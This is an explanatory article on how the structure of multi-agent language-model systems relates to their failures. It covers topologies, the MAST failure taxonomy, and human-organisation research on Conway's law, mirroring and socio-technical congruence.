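# How the structure of multi-agent AI systems shapes where they fail

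## How multi-agent systems are organised and how their failures are classified

A multi-agent AI system is a program in which several language-model agents divide a task and pass instructions and results to one another. Developers build these systems for tasks such as web research, software engineering and office work.

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when ordinary code runs it in a loop. The code supplies instructions and tools, such as a web search or a way to run programs. The model proposes an action, the code carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model proposes the next action. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code around the model. An agent's context is the text the model can use at a given step.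 It has a maximum length, and anything outside it does not affect that step.

One reason to use several agents is the limit on context, since each agent has its own. Agents can also work at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4 model, directing a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents, beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. Both models are now old. The multi-agent runs used about fifteen times as many tokens (the units in which models process text) as an ordinary chat. The report also warns that the design is poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies between agents, including most coding. Rong He's *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reports that only 7.8% of production sessions delegate any work.

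### One report, three subagents

Suppose a user asks a system like Anthropic's for a report on the semiconductor shortage. The request goes to an orchestrator, the agent that splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator makes a plan and saves it to memory outside its context, because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan.

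The orchestrator then starts three subagents, agents that each work on one part. Each receives a brief, the instructions one agent writes for another. According to Anthropic, a usable brief contains an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. One brief might cover the causes of the shortage, another the industries it hit, and a third how governments responded.

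Each subagent starts with a separate context containing its brief, to which its search results are added. The context doesn't include the other two briefs, and it includes the user's original request only if the orchestrator copied it in. The subagents search in parallel, assess the results, search again and return condensed findings. In the version Anthropic described, the orchestrator waits until all three have finished. It cannot steer them in the meantime, and they cannot coordinate with each other. The orchestrator then combines the findings, starts more subagents if something is missing, and writes the report. Another agent matches the claims to their sources and adds citations before the report goes to the user.

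A handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Even with only one round of research, this small job has seven handoffs: three briefs going out, three sets of findings coming back, and the draft going to the citation agent. A trace is the record of all the messages and actions in a run, and nearly all research on how these systems fail is based on traces.

Anthropic's engineers at first let the orchestrator write short briefs, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each did something that its brief permitted. The problem was a specification gap, a choice that several agents must make the same way but that no instruction settles. In this case, the subagents had to choose which shortage the user meant. The briefs also did not specify which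 subagent would cover what.

### Who can send information to whom

The pattern of who can send information to whom is the system's topology. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, distinguished layered, centralised, decentralised and shared-pool communication, and later work still uses their list. Other surveys, such as *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), give hierarchical systems a class of their own. The common types differ in what reaches each agent:

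- In a sequential or layered system, agents form a line or a series of levels, and each sees what the neighbouring stage passes on but nothing that an earlier stage left out.
- In a centralised system, also known as a star, one orchestrator sees the results of every worker, while a worker sees only its own brief and its own work.
- In a hierarchical system, orchestrators direct other orchestrators, and each agent sees messages from the level directly above and the level directly below, so that the top agent works from summaries of summaries.
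- In a decentralised system, any agent can write to any other, and each sees whatever its peers have sent.
- With a shared message pool, agents post to a common store, and each sees the posts to which it subscribes.

The research system in the example is centralised, with one sequential step at the end for citations. Centralised designs are among the most widely used, according to *InconLens* (2026), a study of tools for diagnosing agent behaviour. They are fairly easy to debug because all decisions are made in one place. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this also makes the manager a single point of failure, and its context has to hold the state of the entire job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) includes two other designs: a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs workers that also have limited contact with each other, and an "independent" set-up,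 in which three agents work without contact and a final step merges their outputs.

Papers use these labels inconsistently, especially "flat". In He's paper it means one agent doing the whole task, which is better called a single-agent baseline. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of communication faults, uses it for a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent in a line, plus a direct link that gives the worker's evidence a second path to the decision agent. "Two-path layout" is a clearer name for that. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) uses it for a group of agents with no higher-level agent over them, which amounts to a decentralised system. This inconsistency can mislead readers, because He and Zhou's group each report an important advantage for "flat" but are describing entirely different systems.

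The meaning of "hierarchical" also varies. Zhou and colleagues use it for a layout with a supervisor and a worker, which most definitions would call centralised because it has only one level of delegation.

### Three things that "structure" can mean

A claim that structure causes failure can refer to how the task is divided, the communication paths between agents, or what each agent has in its context. A designer can change any one of these while barely changing the other two.

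Decomposition is the division of the task into subtasks and their assignment to agents. The orchestrator in the example could split the chip report by period, industry or type of source, and messages would still travel along the same paths. Letting the three subagents write to each other would change the topology but not the division of work. The orchestrator could also change visibility alone, by pasting the user's full request into every brief or reducing it to one line, without changing the subtasks or the message paths.

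Topology and visibility are easy to confuse, but a path between agents does not guarantee that useful information travels along it. In the shared pool that Guo and colleagues describe, agents subscribe to messages according to their profiles, so a message an agent needs may never enter its context. Even the orchestrator, which receives every result, can lose its own plan when its context is truncated.

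Experiments often change several of these things together. The two-path layout is a fairly clean comparison because it keeps the sequential workflow's agents and adds a link. The hierarchical layout in the same study replaces the planner, the verifier and the decision agent with one supervisor, which changes the division of labour, the paths and what the contexts contain. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the centralised systems could run for up to five rounds and the decentralised ones debated for three, so the amount of work could differ along with the topology. When two such layouts fail at different rates, readers cannot tell from the labels alone what caused the difference.

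### The MAST taxonomy

Comparing failures across systems requires a common vocabulary. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. The group studied 150 traces closely and drew up a list of 14 failure modes in three groups. To test whether different people would apply the list in the same way, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

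κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of judgements on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.88, which would correspond to agreement on 94% of judgements if they would have agreed on half by chance.

The group then used a language model to apply the taxonomy to MAST-Data, a larger collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. The percentages below come from *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a researcher's commentary on the paper.

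| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The output breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Earlier exchanges drop out of the context | 2.8% |
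| | Unaware of termination conditions | Work continues after it should have stopped | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts from its objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent does not pass on something relevant | 0.85% |
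| | Ignoring another agent's input | A message arrives and has no effect | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes faulty work | 9.1% |

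Some accounts call the first group "specification issues". For example, Anthropic's early research agents kept searching when they already had sufficient results, which fits the mode about termination. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace from the MAST collection that illustrates the other two groups. The agents were building a command-line tool for transferring files. A reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, so the reviewer's message had no effect, which is a case of inter-agent misalignment. The next review accepted those tests as correct, which is a failure of verification.

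The group names are only a loose guide to what caused a failure. Reasoning-action mismatch accounts for about two fifths of the failures under inter-agent misalignment, but an agent working alone can also reason one way and act another. A high count in that group is therefore weak evidence that handoffs were at fault. Step repetition, the most common failure mode overall, does not require a second agent either.

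The 14 percentages in the table add up to 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures. System design accounts for 44% of these failures, inter-agent misalignment for 32% and verification for 24%. The groups are much closer when counted by run. In He's recount, system design failures appear in 58.1% of runs, inter-agent misalignment in 53.3% and verification failures in 55.2%, and 75.3% of runs show at least one failure mode. A run can show several modes from the same group, which add to that group's share of failures but count as only one run, and the verification group has only three modes.

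A model labelled the large collection, and according to Meiklejohn it agreed with human experts 94% of the time. That is good enough for the common failure modes, but information withholding makes up under 1% of failures, so the model's mistakes could outnumber the real cases.

The collection is also uneven. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supply more than four fifths of the traces. The OpenManus traces contain no briefs from one agent to another, and according to He, 95% of the AG2 records do not show where one speaker gives way to the next. Liu's group studied whether topology and failure type are associated, using 851 of the traces. Of these, 430 came from shared-pool systems, 256 from layered ones, 165 from centralised ones and none from decentralised ones. The labels apply to whole traces, so finding the handoff at which a run went wrong requires first reconstructing the handoffs from logs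 whose format differs for each framework.

The models that produced these traces date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models far surpass them. The headline failure rates of 41% to 87% across the frameworks, and the percentages in the table, are therefore out of date.

The categories have lasted better. Liu and colleagues used all 14 modes as their diagnostic labels in October 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, matches the three groups to three places for a check: the specifications each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for calling the joint work complete. Some evidence also suggests that 150 traces were enough to identify the broad groups. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds a separate taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs recovered all of its 6 main categories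 and 11 subcategories, but only 80.8% of its 26 finest labels. If MAST behaves similarly, its three groups probably cover the main kinds of failure, and any modes it missed would be rare.

Researchers who find MAST insufficient mostly want failure categories that are more specific or closer to the cause. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) treats MAST as the reference catalogue and a strong baseline, but argues that useful categories for a given system have to come from that system's own traces, because no general list reflects its tools, roles and subject. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) discusses MAST alongside AgentFail, a taxonomy that sorts failures by root cause and separates faults in an agent from faults in the workflow or the platform.

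Another gap comes from using benchmark tasks, where a failure usually shows up as a wrong answer or an unfinished job. A collection of failed benchmark runs leaves out incidents like those covered in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which happened in a production system. No task visibly failed and no detector raised an alert, and people discovered the incidents hours to months later.

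## The mirroring hypothesis and its evidence in human organisations

Researchers studied how a group's structure affects its work long before anyone built teams of AI agents. Much of that research concerns the mirroring hypothesis, the claim that the ties among people working on something match the dependencies in the work. Two subtasks have a dependency when a choice in one constrains the other. If the hypothesis holds, knowing who talks to whom gives some idea of which parts of a product fit together and which parts nobody checked against each other.

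### Conway's law

The best-known version of the mirroring hypothesis is Conway's law. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that any organisation that designs a system is "constrained to produce designs which are copies" of its own communication structure.

Conway treats the system and the organisation that designed it as two graphs. Each subsystem has a group that designed it, though one group may have designed several. If two subsystems have to work together, their designers must have communicated to agree on an interface (a specification of how the parts connect). Designers of unrelated subsystems had nothing to negotiate. Every link between two subsystems therefore corresponds to a link between groups, unless the same group designed both. If each subsystem has its own group, the two graphs are identical.

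Conway admitted in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. His argument also covers only parts that work together successfully. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) notes that designers who never communicate may still leave latent dependencies between their components, which can make the system break down. One would therefore expect failures where components depend on each other but their designers have not communicated.

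The evidence in Conway's article is anecdotal. In one example, a contract research organisation had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. It assigned five people to the COBOL compiler, which ended up running in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. Conway's account of this example doesn't include who talked to whom.

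Conway pointed out that each time someone delegates part of a job and narrows a colleague's scope, some designs become impractical because the communication paths they need don't exist. Whoever first divides the work has therefore already made design decisions, perhaps without noticing. Conway advised managers to organise a design effort around the need for communication and to keep the organisation flexible, since the first design is almost never the best and a new design changes who needs to talk.

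The organisation theorist James Thompson had reached a similar conclusion in 1967. He recommended grouping the people whose tasks depended on each other most, so that the work would shape the organisation. Conway's law describes the opposite influence, that of the organisation on the product. The modern definition of mirroring does not specify which causes the other.

### Two networks

Colfer and Baldwin define mirroring as a correspondence between two networks. In the technical network, the nodes are tasks or components, and a link means that a change in one may require a change in the other. In the organisational network, the nodes are the people or teams responsible for those tasks, and the links are ties such as communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer. The system is mirrored if both networks have links in the same places.

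Suppose Alice has task 1, Bob has task 2 and Carol has task 3. Task 2 depends on task 1, and there are no other dependencies. Under mirroring, Alice and Bob would have a tie, and Carol would have no tie to either of them.

The hypothesis has a descriptive form, that organisations usually mirror the structure of the systems they build, and a normative form, that organisations perform better when they do. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a pattern can be common without being useful. Predicting failures requires the normative form.

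The main reason to expect mirroring is that it saves mental effort, since nobody can keep all of a complex system in mind. If most dependencies fall inside the parts, each team needs to understand only its own part and a few rules for connecting it to the rest. The software engineer David Parnas recommended dividing programs this way in the 1970s, a principle known as information hiding. Communication also takes time, and the number of possible pairs grows from 28 among eight people to 3,160 among eighty. Mirroring concentrates conversation where problems are likely. Nobody has to plan it, because people whose decisions keep affecting each other will start talking and continue for as long as they need to.

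This reasoning also implies that a system simple enough for one person to understand doesn't need mirroring. Not every dependency requires people to talk, either, because two people who follow the same well-understood standard can work separately. They need to talk when one can't choose well without predicting what the other will do, which organisation theorists call epistemic interdependence.

### How far one change can spread

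To compare the two networks, researchers need a way to record dependencies. A design structure matrix is a table with the same components down the side and across the top. A mark means that the component in that row depends on the component in that column. Here is one for four parts of an imaginary online shop:

| | Checkout | Prices | Tax rules | Country list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkout** | | X | | |
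| **Prices** | | | X | |
| **Tax rules** | | | | X |
| **Country list** | | | | |

The table has only three direct dependencies, but a change to the country list could force a change to the tax rules, then to the prices, then to the checkout. Matrix multiplication finds these chains. Write M for the table, with 1 for a mark and 0 for an empty cell. M² then has an entry wherever a chain of two links connects two components, and M³ does the same for chains of three. Adding the identity matrix I, which counts each component as depending on itself, gives the visibility matrix:

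V = I + M + M² + M³

In this example, 10 of the 16 cells in V are filled, so the propagation cost, which is the share of filled cells, is 62.5%. On average, a change to one component could affect 62.5% of the components, including the one that changed.

Suppose instead that the checkout looks up the prices, the tax rules and the country list directly, and those three don't depend on one another. There are still three direct dependencies but no longer any chains, so only 7 cells are filled and the propagation cost falls to 44%. The arrangement of dependencies can matter as much as their number. Propagation cost measures how far a change could reach, and many changes will stop well short of that.

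### The same product from two kinds of organisation

If a program's function determined its structure, programs that do the same job should have similar structures whoever wrote them. *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested this on pairs of similar programs. In each pair, one program came from a large, scattered open-source community and the other from a close-knit team, usually in a company. For example, 138 people from 27 countries had contributed to the finance program GnuCash, while a handful of programmers at one site had written its counterpart, MyBooks. The researchers recorded a dependency whenever one source file called a function in another, and calculated each program's propagation cost. They expected the scattered communities to produce more modular programs, in which changes spread less.

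| Product | Scattered community | Close-knit team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

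All the differences are large and in the expected direction. In Solaris, which has about 12,000 source files, a change to one file could reach about 2,700 on average. The largest gap is a factor of about six, which matches the figure in MacCormack and colleagues' published abstract. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2008) gave a factor of eight in an earlier working paper, but the figures in the table do not support it.

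As in the online shop, these gaps come from how the direct dependencies link up, not from how many there are. StarCalc has slightly fewer direct dependencies than Gnumeric relative to its size, yet its propagation cost is more than twice as high.

The sample covers only five kinds of product, because Linux appears twice. If the type of organisation made no difference, all five would favour the scattered community by chance about 3% of the time. StarWriter and StarCalc came from the same company's office suite, and counting them as one case raises the figure to about 6%. MacCormack and colleagues also report highly significant differences between the files within each pair, but files in one program share the same chains of dependencies, so the thousands of files are not independent tests.

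Selection is another problem. The group included only successful open-source projects with at least 300 source files, and could study company software only where they had access to the code. For several pairs, they used a product that a company had later released as open source. Berkeley DB was open source all along, but a small team wrote it. The study therefore compares scattered with close-knit development, which the labels "open" and "commercial" describe only roughly. The group matched the programs by type and approximate size but did not check that they had the same functions.

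Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs. MacCormack and colleagues found that one person had made almost 40% of its changes and four people about 70%. In the Apache web server, which has a propagation cost below 1%, the top four contributors had made less than 25%. Gnumeric was thus closer to a small team's product, which fits the hypothesis. But the group looked for this explanation after seeing the anomaly, and other explanations are possible. StarCalc, also a spreadsheet, has the highest propagation cost among the close-knit teams' products, so spreadsheets may need a tighter design. Gnumeric's yearly contributors also fell from more than 50 to between 10 and 15, and MacCormack and colleagues suggest that its tangled code may have discouraged people from contributing.

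That last possibility reverses cause and effect, and the same doubt applies to the whole study. Scattered volunteers rarely meet, so they may create fewer connections between parts. Project leaders may also choose a modular design because volunteers could not contribute to any other kind. Or volunteers may pick the most modular of many early projects and abandon the rest, in which case modularity made open development possible. The sample contains only projects that survived, so it cannot separate these explanations. An episode in Colfer and Baldwin's review shows that a design can come first. Open-source developers rejected Netscape's Mozilla code as too complex, and a close-knit team inside the company then deliberately rebuilt it in a more modular form.

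The two kinds of organisation also differ in several ways, including goals, location, authority and membership. Nobody checked whether the people who wrote two dependent files had talked to each other. The study is good evidence that the type of organisation and the structure of its product are correlated, but much weaker evidence about communication paths.

### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, most of them published between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 68 were descriptive, asking whether ties and dependencies matched:

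| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All firms and industries** | **50** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** |
| **Open collaborative projects** | **18** | **5 (28%)** | **3 (17%)** | **10 (56%)** |

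Mirroring is clearly common in firms, but each row is based on a different measure. Within firms, researchers mostly compared dependencies with communication, which is close to what Conway had in mind. In the studies of buyers and suppliers, they usually looked at whether a company made a component itself or bought it. In the industry studies, products became more modular before the industry split into specialised firms, so the product shaped the organisations. The 16 studies within firms are the most relevant to a question about communication paths, and 12 of them found mirroring.

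*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2010), an earlier version of the review, covered 102 studies and found support in 69% of cases. Support was strongest within firms, weaker across firms and weakest in open collaboration. The 69% covers every kind of organisation and both descriptive and normative studies, while the 70% in the 2016 table covers only descriptive studies of firms and industries. Including the open projects lowers the 2016 figure to 59%.

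The other 74 studies were normative, and 64 of them concerned firms. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 cases and unmirrored ones did badly in 10, as the hypothesis predicts. However, unmirrored organisations did well in 13 cases, mirrored ones did badly in 6, and partly mirrored ones did well in 20. Some studies count in more than one category. These counts don't measure the odds of success, because researchers prefer to study successful firms, and successes outnumber failures by three to one. The reviewers also screened out experiments and simulations, so the evidence is observational. A few studies of individual projects have linked mismatched communication to defects, which is a more direct test.

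### Hidden dependencies and the mirroring trap

All ten unmirrored firms that did badly made the same mistake, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularisation. They divided the work to fit a design they believed was modular, but they had not noticed dependencies between the separated tasks. In a related case, Chrysler outsourced the windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee to a supplier, with explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again. On the second attempt they spoke by phone daily and met regularly, and the design succeeded.

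In such cases, the organisation chart may match the planned design perfectly, but it doesn't match the actual dependencies. The subagents that investigated different chip shortages had a similar problem, because their orchestrator had divided the job without deciding which shortage they should all investigate.

An organisation whose structure matches the real dependencies in its product can still run into trouble when those dependencies change. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the components fit together. A maker of ceiling fans understands motors and blades. A portable fan has the same components, but its motor, blades and housing affect one another in new ways, so part of what the company knows no longer applies. In the mid-1970s, Xerox faced competitors with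 smaller and more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

Henderson and Clark attribute such failures to what happens after an industry settles on a standard design. Engineers stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. The firm's communication channels, its habits about which information to pass on, and its ways of solving problems continue to reflect how the parts fit together in that design. These save effort as long as the design stays the same. When it changes, the people who now need to talk may have no channel, and their routines give them no reason to notice. Their example is the makers of equipment for printing circuits onto chips, where the leading firm lost its position with each new generation of machines.

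This is the mirroring trap, and Colfer and Baldwin found it in five of the normative studies. In one, relying on ties from an earlier design led to flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

Partial mirroring defends against both problems. The firm still divides the tasks, but some people learn about parts they do not work on. This is especially common in companies that assemble a complex product from other firms' components and are responsible for the whole. Their wider knowledge helps them notice dependencies that the official division of work leaves out. Partial mirroring costs more than strict mirroring. All 20 partly mirrored cases in the literature did well, but this record is probably too favourable, since the authors suspect that researchers didn't study firms where it failed.

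### Coordinating through the work itself

Open-source projects are the largest exception to mirroring. Of the ten studies that found no mirroring there, five described temporary groups that worked closely together for short periods, four described core developers who contributed to many modules, and one was flawed. Colfer and Baldwin argue that the temporary groups do not really contradict the hypothesis, because their members communicate heavily while they work. Reclassifying those five studies would raise the share of open-source studies that support mirroring from 28% to 56%, so the result depends a good deal on whether a brief exchange counts as a tie. The supporting evidence is also weak, because four of the five studies that found mirroring showed only that open-source code is modular. Just one found that communication matched the dependencies.

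These projects instead have actionable transparency, which means everyone can see the current state of the work and change it. A contributor can inspect the code, change it and see the result without asking anyone. In some programming contests, entrants could read, copy and alter each other's code, and a winning entry could contain the work of dozens of people. Coordination through traces left in the work is called stigmergy, and social insects also rely on it.

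Stigmergy requires that contributors can choose well without predicting what others will do next. It suits small changes to code that is easy to understand, and works better when people can undo harmful changes. Even very modular programs usually have a core where dependencies are dense. Many open-source projects also have a small group of core developers who work across the whole system and talk to each other often. As of 2016, nobody had tested whether those developers work mainly on the core of the code, as the mirroring hypothesis would predict.

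## Whether mismatched communication predicts defects in human teams

Even if mirroring is common, an auditor can't use it to locate faults without separate evidence that defects occur more often where two parts depend on each other but the people responsible for them did not communicate.

A full test needs records of dependencies, communication, and the defects or delays that followed. Some of the best-known studies lack one of these.

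### One jet engine

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, studied the design of the PW4098, a large aircraft engine made by Pratt & Whitney. Each of the engine's 54 components had its own design team, which makes it easy to compare the links between components with the communication between teams. The teams belonged to eight groups, one for each of the engine's systems, such as the fan or the combustion chamber.

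The researchers first asked experienced engineers which components depended on which others to work properly. A dependency could be spatial or structural, or involve a flow of material, energy or information. The engineers rated each type on a scale from −2 to +2. The researchers added up the sizes of the ratings, ignoring the signs, and called an interface strong if the total was above 4. They then surveyed key members of the teams about whom they had asked for technical information during detailed design. Both relations have a direction, so 54 components give 2,862 ordered pairs:

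| | Interface between the components | No interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams interacted** | 349 | 74 |
| **Teams did not interact** | 220 | 2,219 |

For 220 of the 569 interfaces, or 39%, the teams responsible did not interact directly. The two networks agree in 90% of the pairs, but that figure is less useful because most of those pairs have neither an interface nor an interaction.

Most of these gaps lay between groups. According to the supplement to Sosa and colleagues' paper, teams covered 81% of the interfaces within their own group but only 48% of those with other groups, so about 176 of the 220 unmatched interfaces were between groups. Teams covered strong interfaces more often than weak ones overall (72% against 53%), but the gap was smaller between groups (54% against 45%) and could be due to chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that teams had mistaken many strong interfaces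 with other groups for weak ones, and so had not planned how to handle them.

One statistical result seems to contradict this. When the researchers controlled for the tendency of interfaces and conversations to cluster inside groups, the link between having an interface and talking was stronger across group boundaries. The paper's counts show how both can be true. Two teams in the same group talked in about a fifth of cases when their components had no interface, and in 81% of cases when they did. For teams in different groups, the figures were about 2% and 48%. An interface therefore made a larger proportional difference between groups, but about half of the interfaces between groups still had no matching conversation.

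Missing a weak interface typically led to a slight loss of performance or durability. Two missed strong interfaces, both between teams from different groups, caused major setbacks. One put excessive loads on hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild the test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component. Nobody discovered the problem until the first engines were in service, and it cost much more to fix.

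Pratt & Whitney had tried to prevent such problems with a written requirements document that teams updated regularly. In two cases, teams kept to the stated requirements and saw no need to meet. The document did not define some of the ways loads passed between their components, so the teams missed them.

These cases show how a communication gap can become a defect, but not how often this happens. Sosa and colleagues did not measure defects for every interface, so they could not compare defects at matched and unmatched interfaces. Most of the 220 gaps evidently did not cause a disaster. Some probably left no gap in knowledge, because teams in the same group often got information through a third team. The analysis also leaves out six integration teams, which had no component of their own and talked to almost everyone.

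Of the 74 interactions without an interface, 25 were between systems that the researchers classed as modular, meaning that their outside interfaces were mostly with a few neighbouring systems. Many of these 25 concerned real dependencies that the experts had not listed. An auditor who starts from an official list of dependencies should expect it to be incomplete, and can use unexpected conversations to help find what is missing.

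### Calculating congruence

Interviewing experts about every pair of components is slow, and the answers go out of date. Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues (2006) developed a way to use the records that software teams already keep to infer who needs to coordinate. Their measure, socio-technical congruence, is the share of the required coordination that took place.

Take the imaginary online shop again, with three programmers. The first table, A, records who changed which file:

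| A | Checkout | Prices | Tax rules | Country list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second table, D, records how often two files changed together in earlier work, which is a sign that they depend on each other:

| D | Checkout | Prices | Tax rules | Country list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkout** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
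| **Prices** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Tax rules** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Country list** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying A by D gives, for each person, the files linked to the ones that person changed. For Alice, who changed the checkout, the only entry is a 3 under prices. Multiplying the result by Aᵀ, which is A with its rows and columns swapped, replaces those files with the people who changed them:

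R = A × D × Aᵀ

| R | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Alice needs to coordinate with Bob, and Bob with Carol, but Alice and Carol don't need to coordinate with each other. The 8 comes from the link between Bob's two files, which he can handle alone.

The last step is to compare R with a table of actual coordination:

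congruence = (pairs that needed to coordinate and did) / (pairs that needed to coordinate)

If Alice and Bob talked but Bob and Carol did not, congruence is 1/2. A conversation between Alice and Carol would not change it, since only required coordination counts. The measure also ignores the size of the numbers in R, so a weak dependency counts as much as a strong one.

### Completion times and failures at two companies

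Cataldo and colleagues reported in 2006 that higher congruence shortened development time. The fullest account of the evidence is *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013). It repeats results from 2008 for a company that made a data storage product, with 114 developers at three sites, and adds a second company that made embedded software for cars, with 380 developers at eight sites.

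One measure of actual coordination counted two developers as coordinated if they belonged to the same team, and another if they worked at the same site. Both show that the developers had an opportunity to talk, but not whether they did. At the storage company, the researchers could also see who had commented on the same work request and who had discussed it in the company's chat channels. Three people who did not know the research questions read the chat logs and recorded who had discussed each request.

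Requests with higher congruence took less time to complete at both companies, after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the developers' experience, the teams' workload and other factors. This was true for all four measures of congruence at the storage company and for the two available at the car supplier. Each effect was fairly small, but together they made congruence the second most important factor in shortening completion times at the storage company and the third at the car supplier, behind experience.

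Distance has a similar effect. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) found that work items spread over several sites took about two and a half times as long as similar items at a single site.

Cataldo and Herbsleb also studied failures, which are more relevant here than delays. For each source file, they checked whether anyone had later changed it to fix a failure. At the storage company, they used failures that appeared after release. Such failures are rare at the car supplier because they can lead to a recall, so there they used failures found in integration and system testing.

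Files whose changes had higher congruence were less likely to need a fix. At the storage company, moving from the lowest to the highest observed same-team congruence (0.156 to 0.421) lowered the estimated probability of a failure by 18.6%. At the car supplier, the reduction was only 7.6%, even though the range was much wider (0.009 to 0.891). One property of the code had a far larger effect. A file was less likely to fail if the files linked to it were also closely linked to one another, and moving from the lowest to the highest value of that measure cut the estimated probability by 71.6% and 90.4% at the two companies.

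In these projects, how the code fits together is therefore a better single predictor of failures than who sat on the same team. Communication still adds some information. In the storage company analysis that included chat and comments, each had its own statistically significant association with fewer failures.

The people each developer needed to coordinate with also kept changing. In an average month, a developer at the storage company had about 27 colleagues to coordinate with, about 3 of them new since the previous month. At the car supplier, the average was about 26, with 5 new. Same-team congruence fell over time at both companies, as new dependencies appeared between teams that managers had set up for an earlier version of the work. At the storage company, 18 developers made half of all the changes. They had more work that crossed team boundaries than their colleagues did, and over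 time they became good at reaching the right people through chat and comments. The other developers used the same tools but never reached high congruence through them.

### Cars and Windows Vista

In *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010) measured quality by warranty repairs on vehicles from a major car maker, which is a better measure than most studies use. They compared the network of dependencies between subsystems with the network of communication and found that mismatches were associated with worse quality. This is close to the test an auditor would want, because it includes data on dependencies, communication and defects.

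Gokpinar and colleagues also found an inverted-U relationship between a subsystem's centrality in the product and its quality problems. Subsystems with a moderate number of connections had the most problems, so checking only the most connected ones would have missed the worst. Perhaps engineers already give the most connected subsystems extra attention, while the least connected have few interfaces to get wrong.

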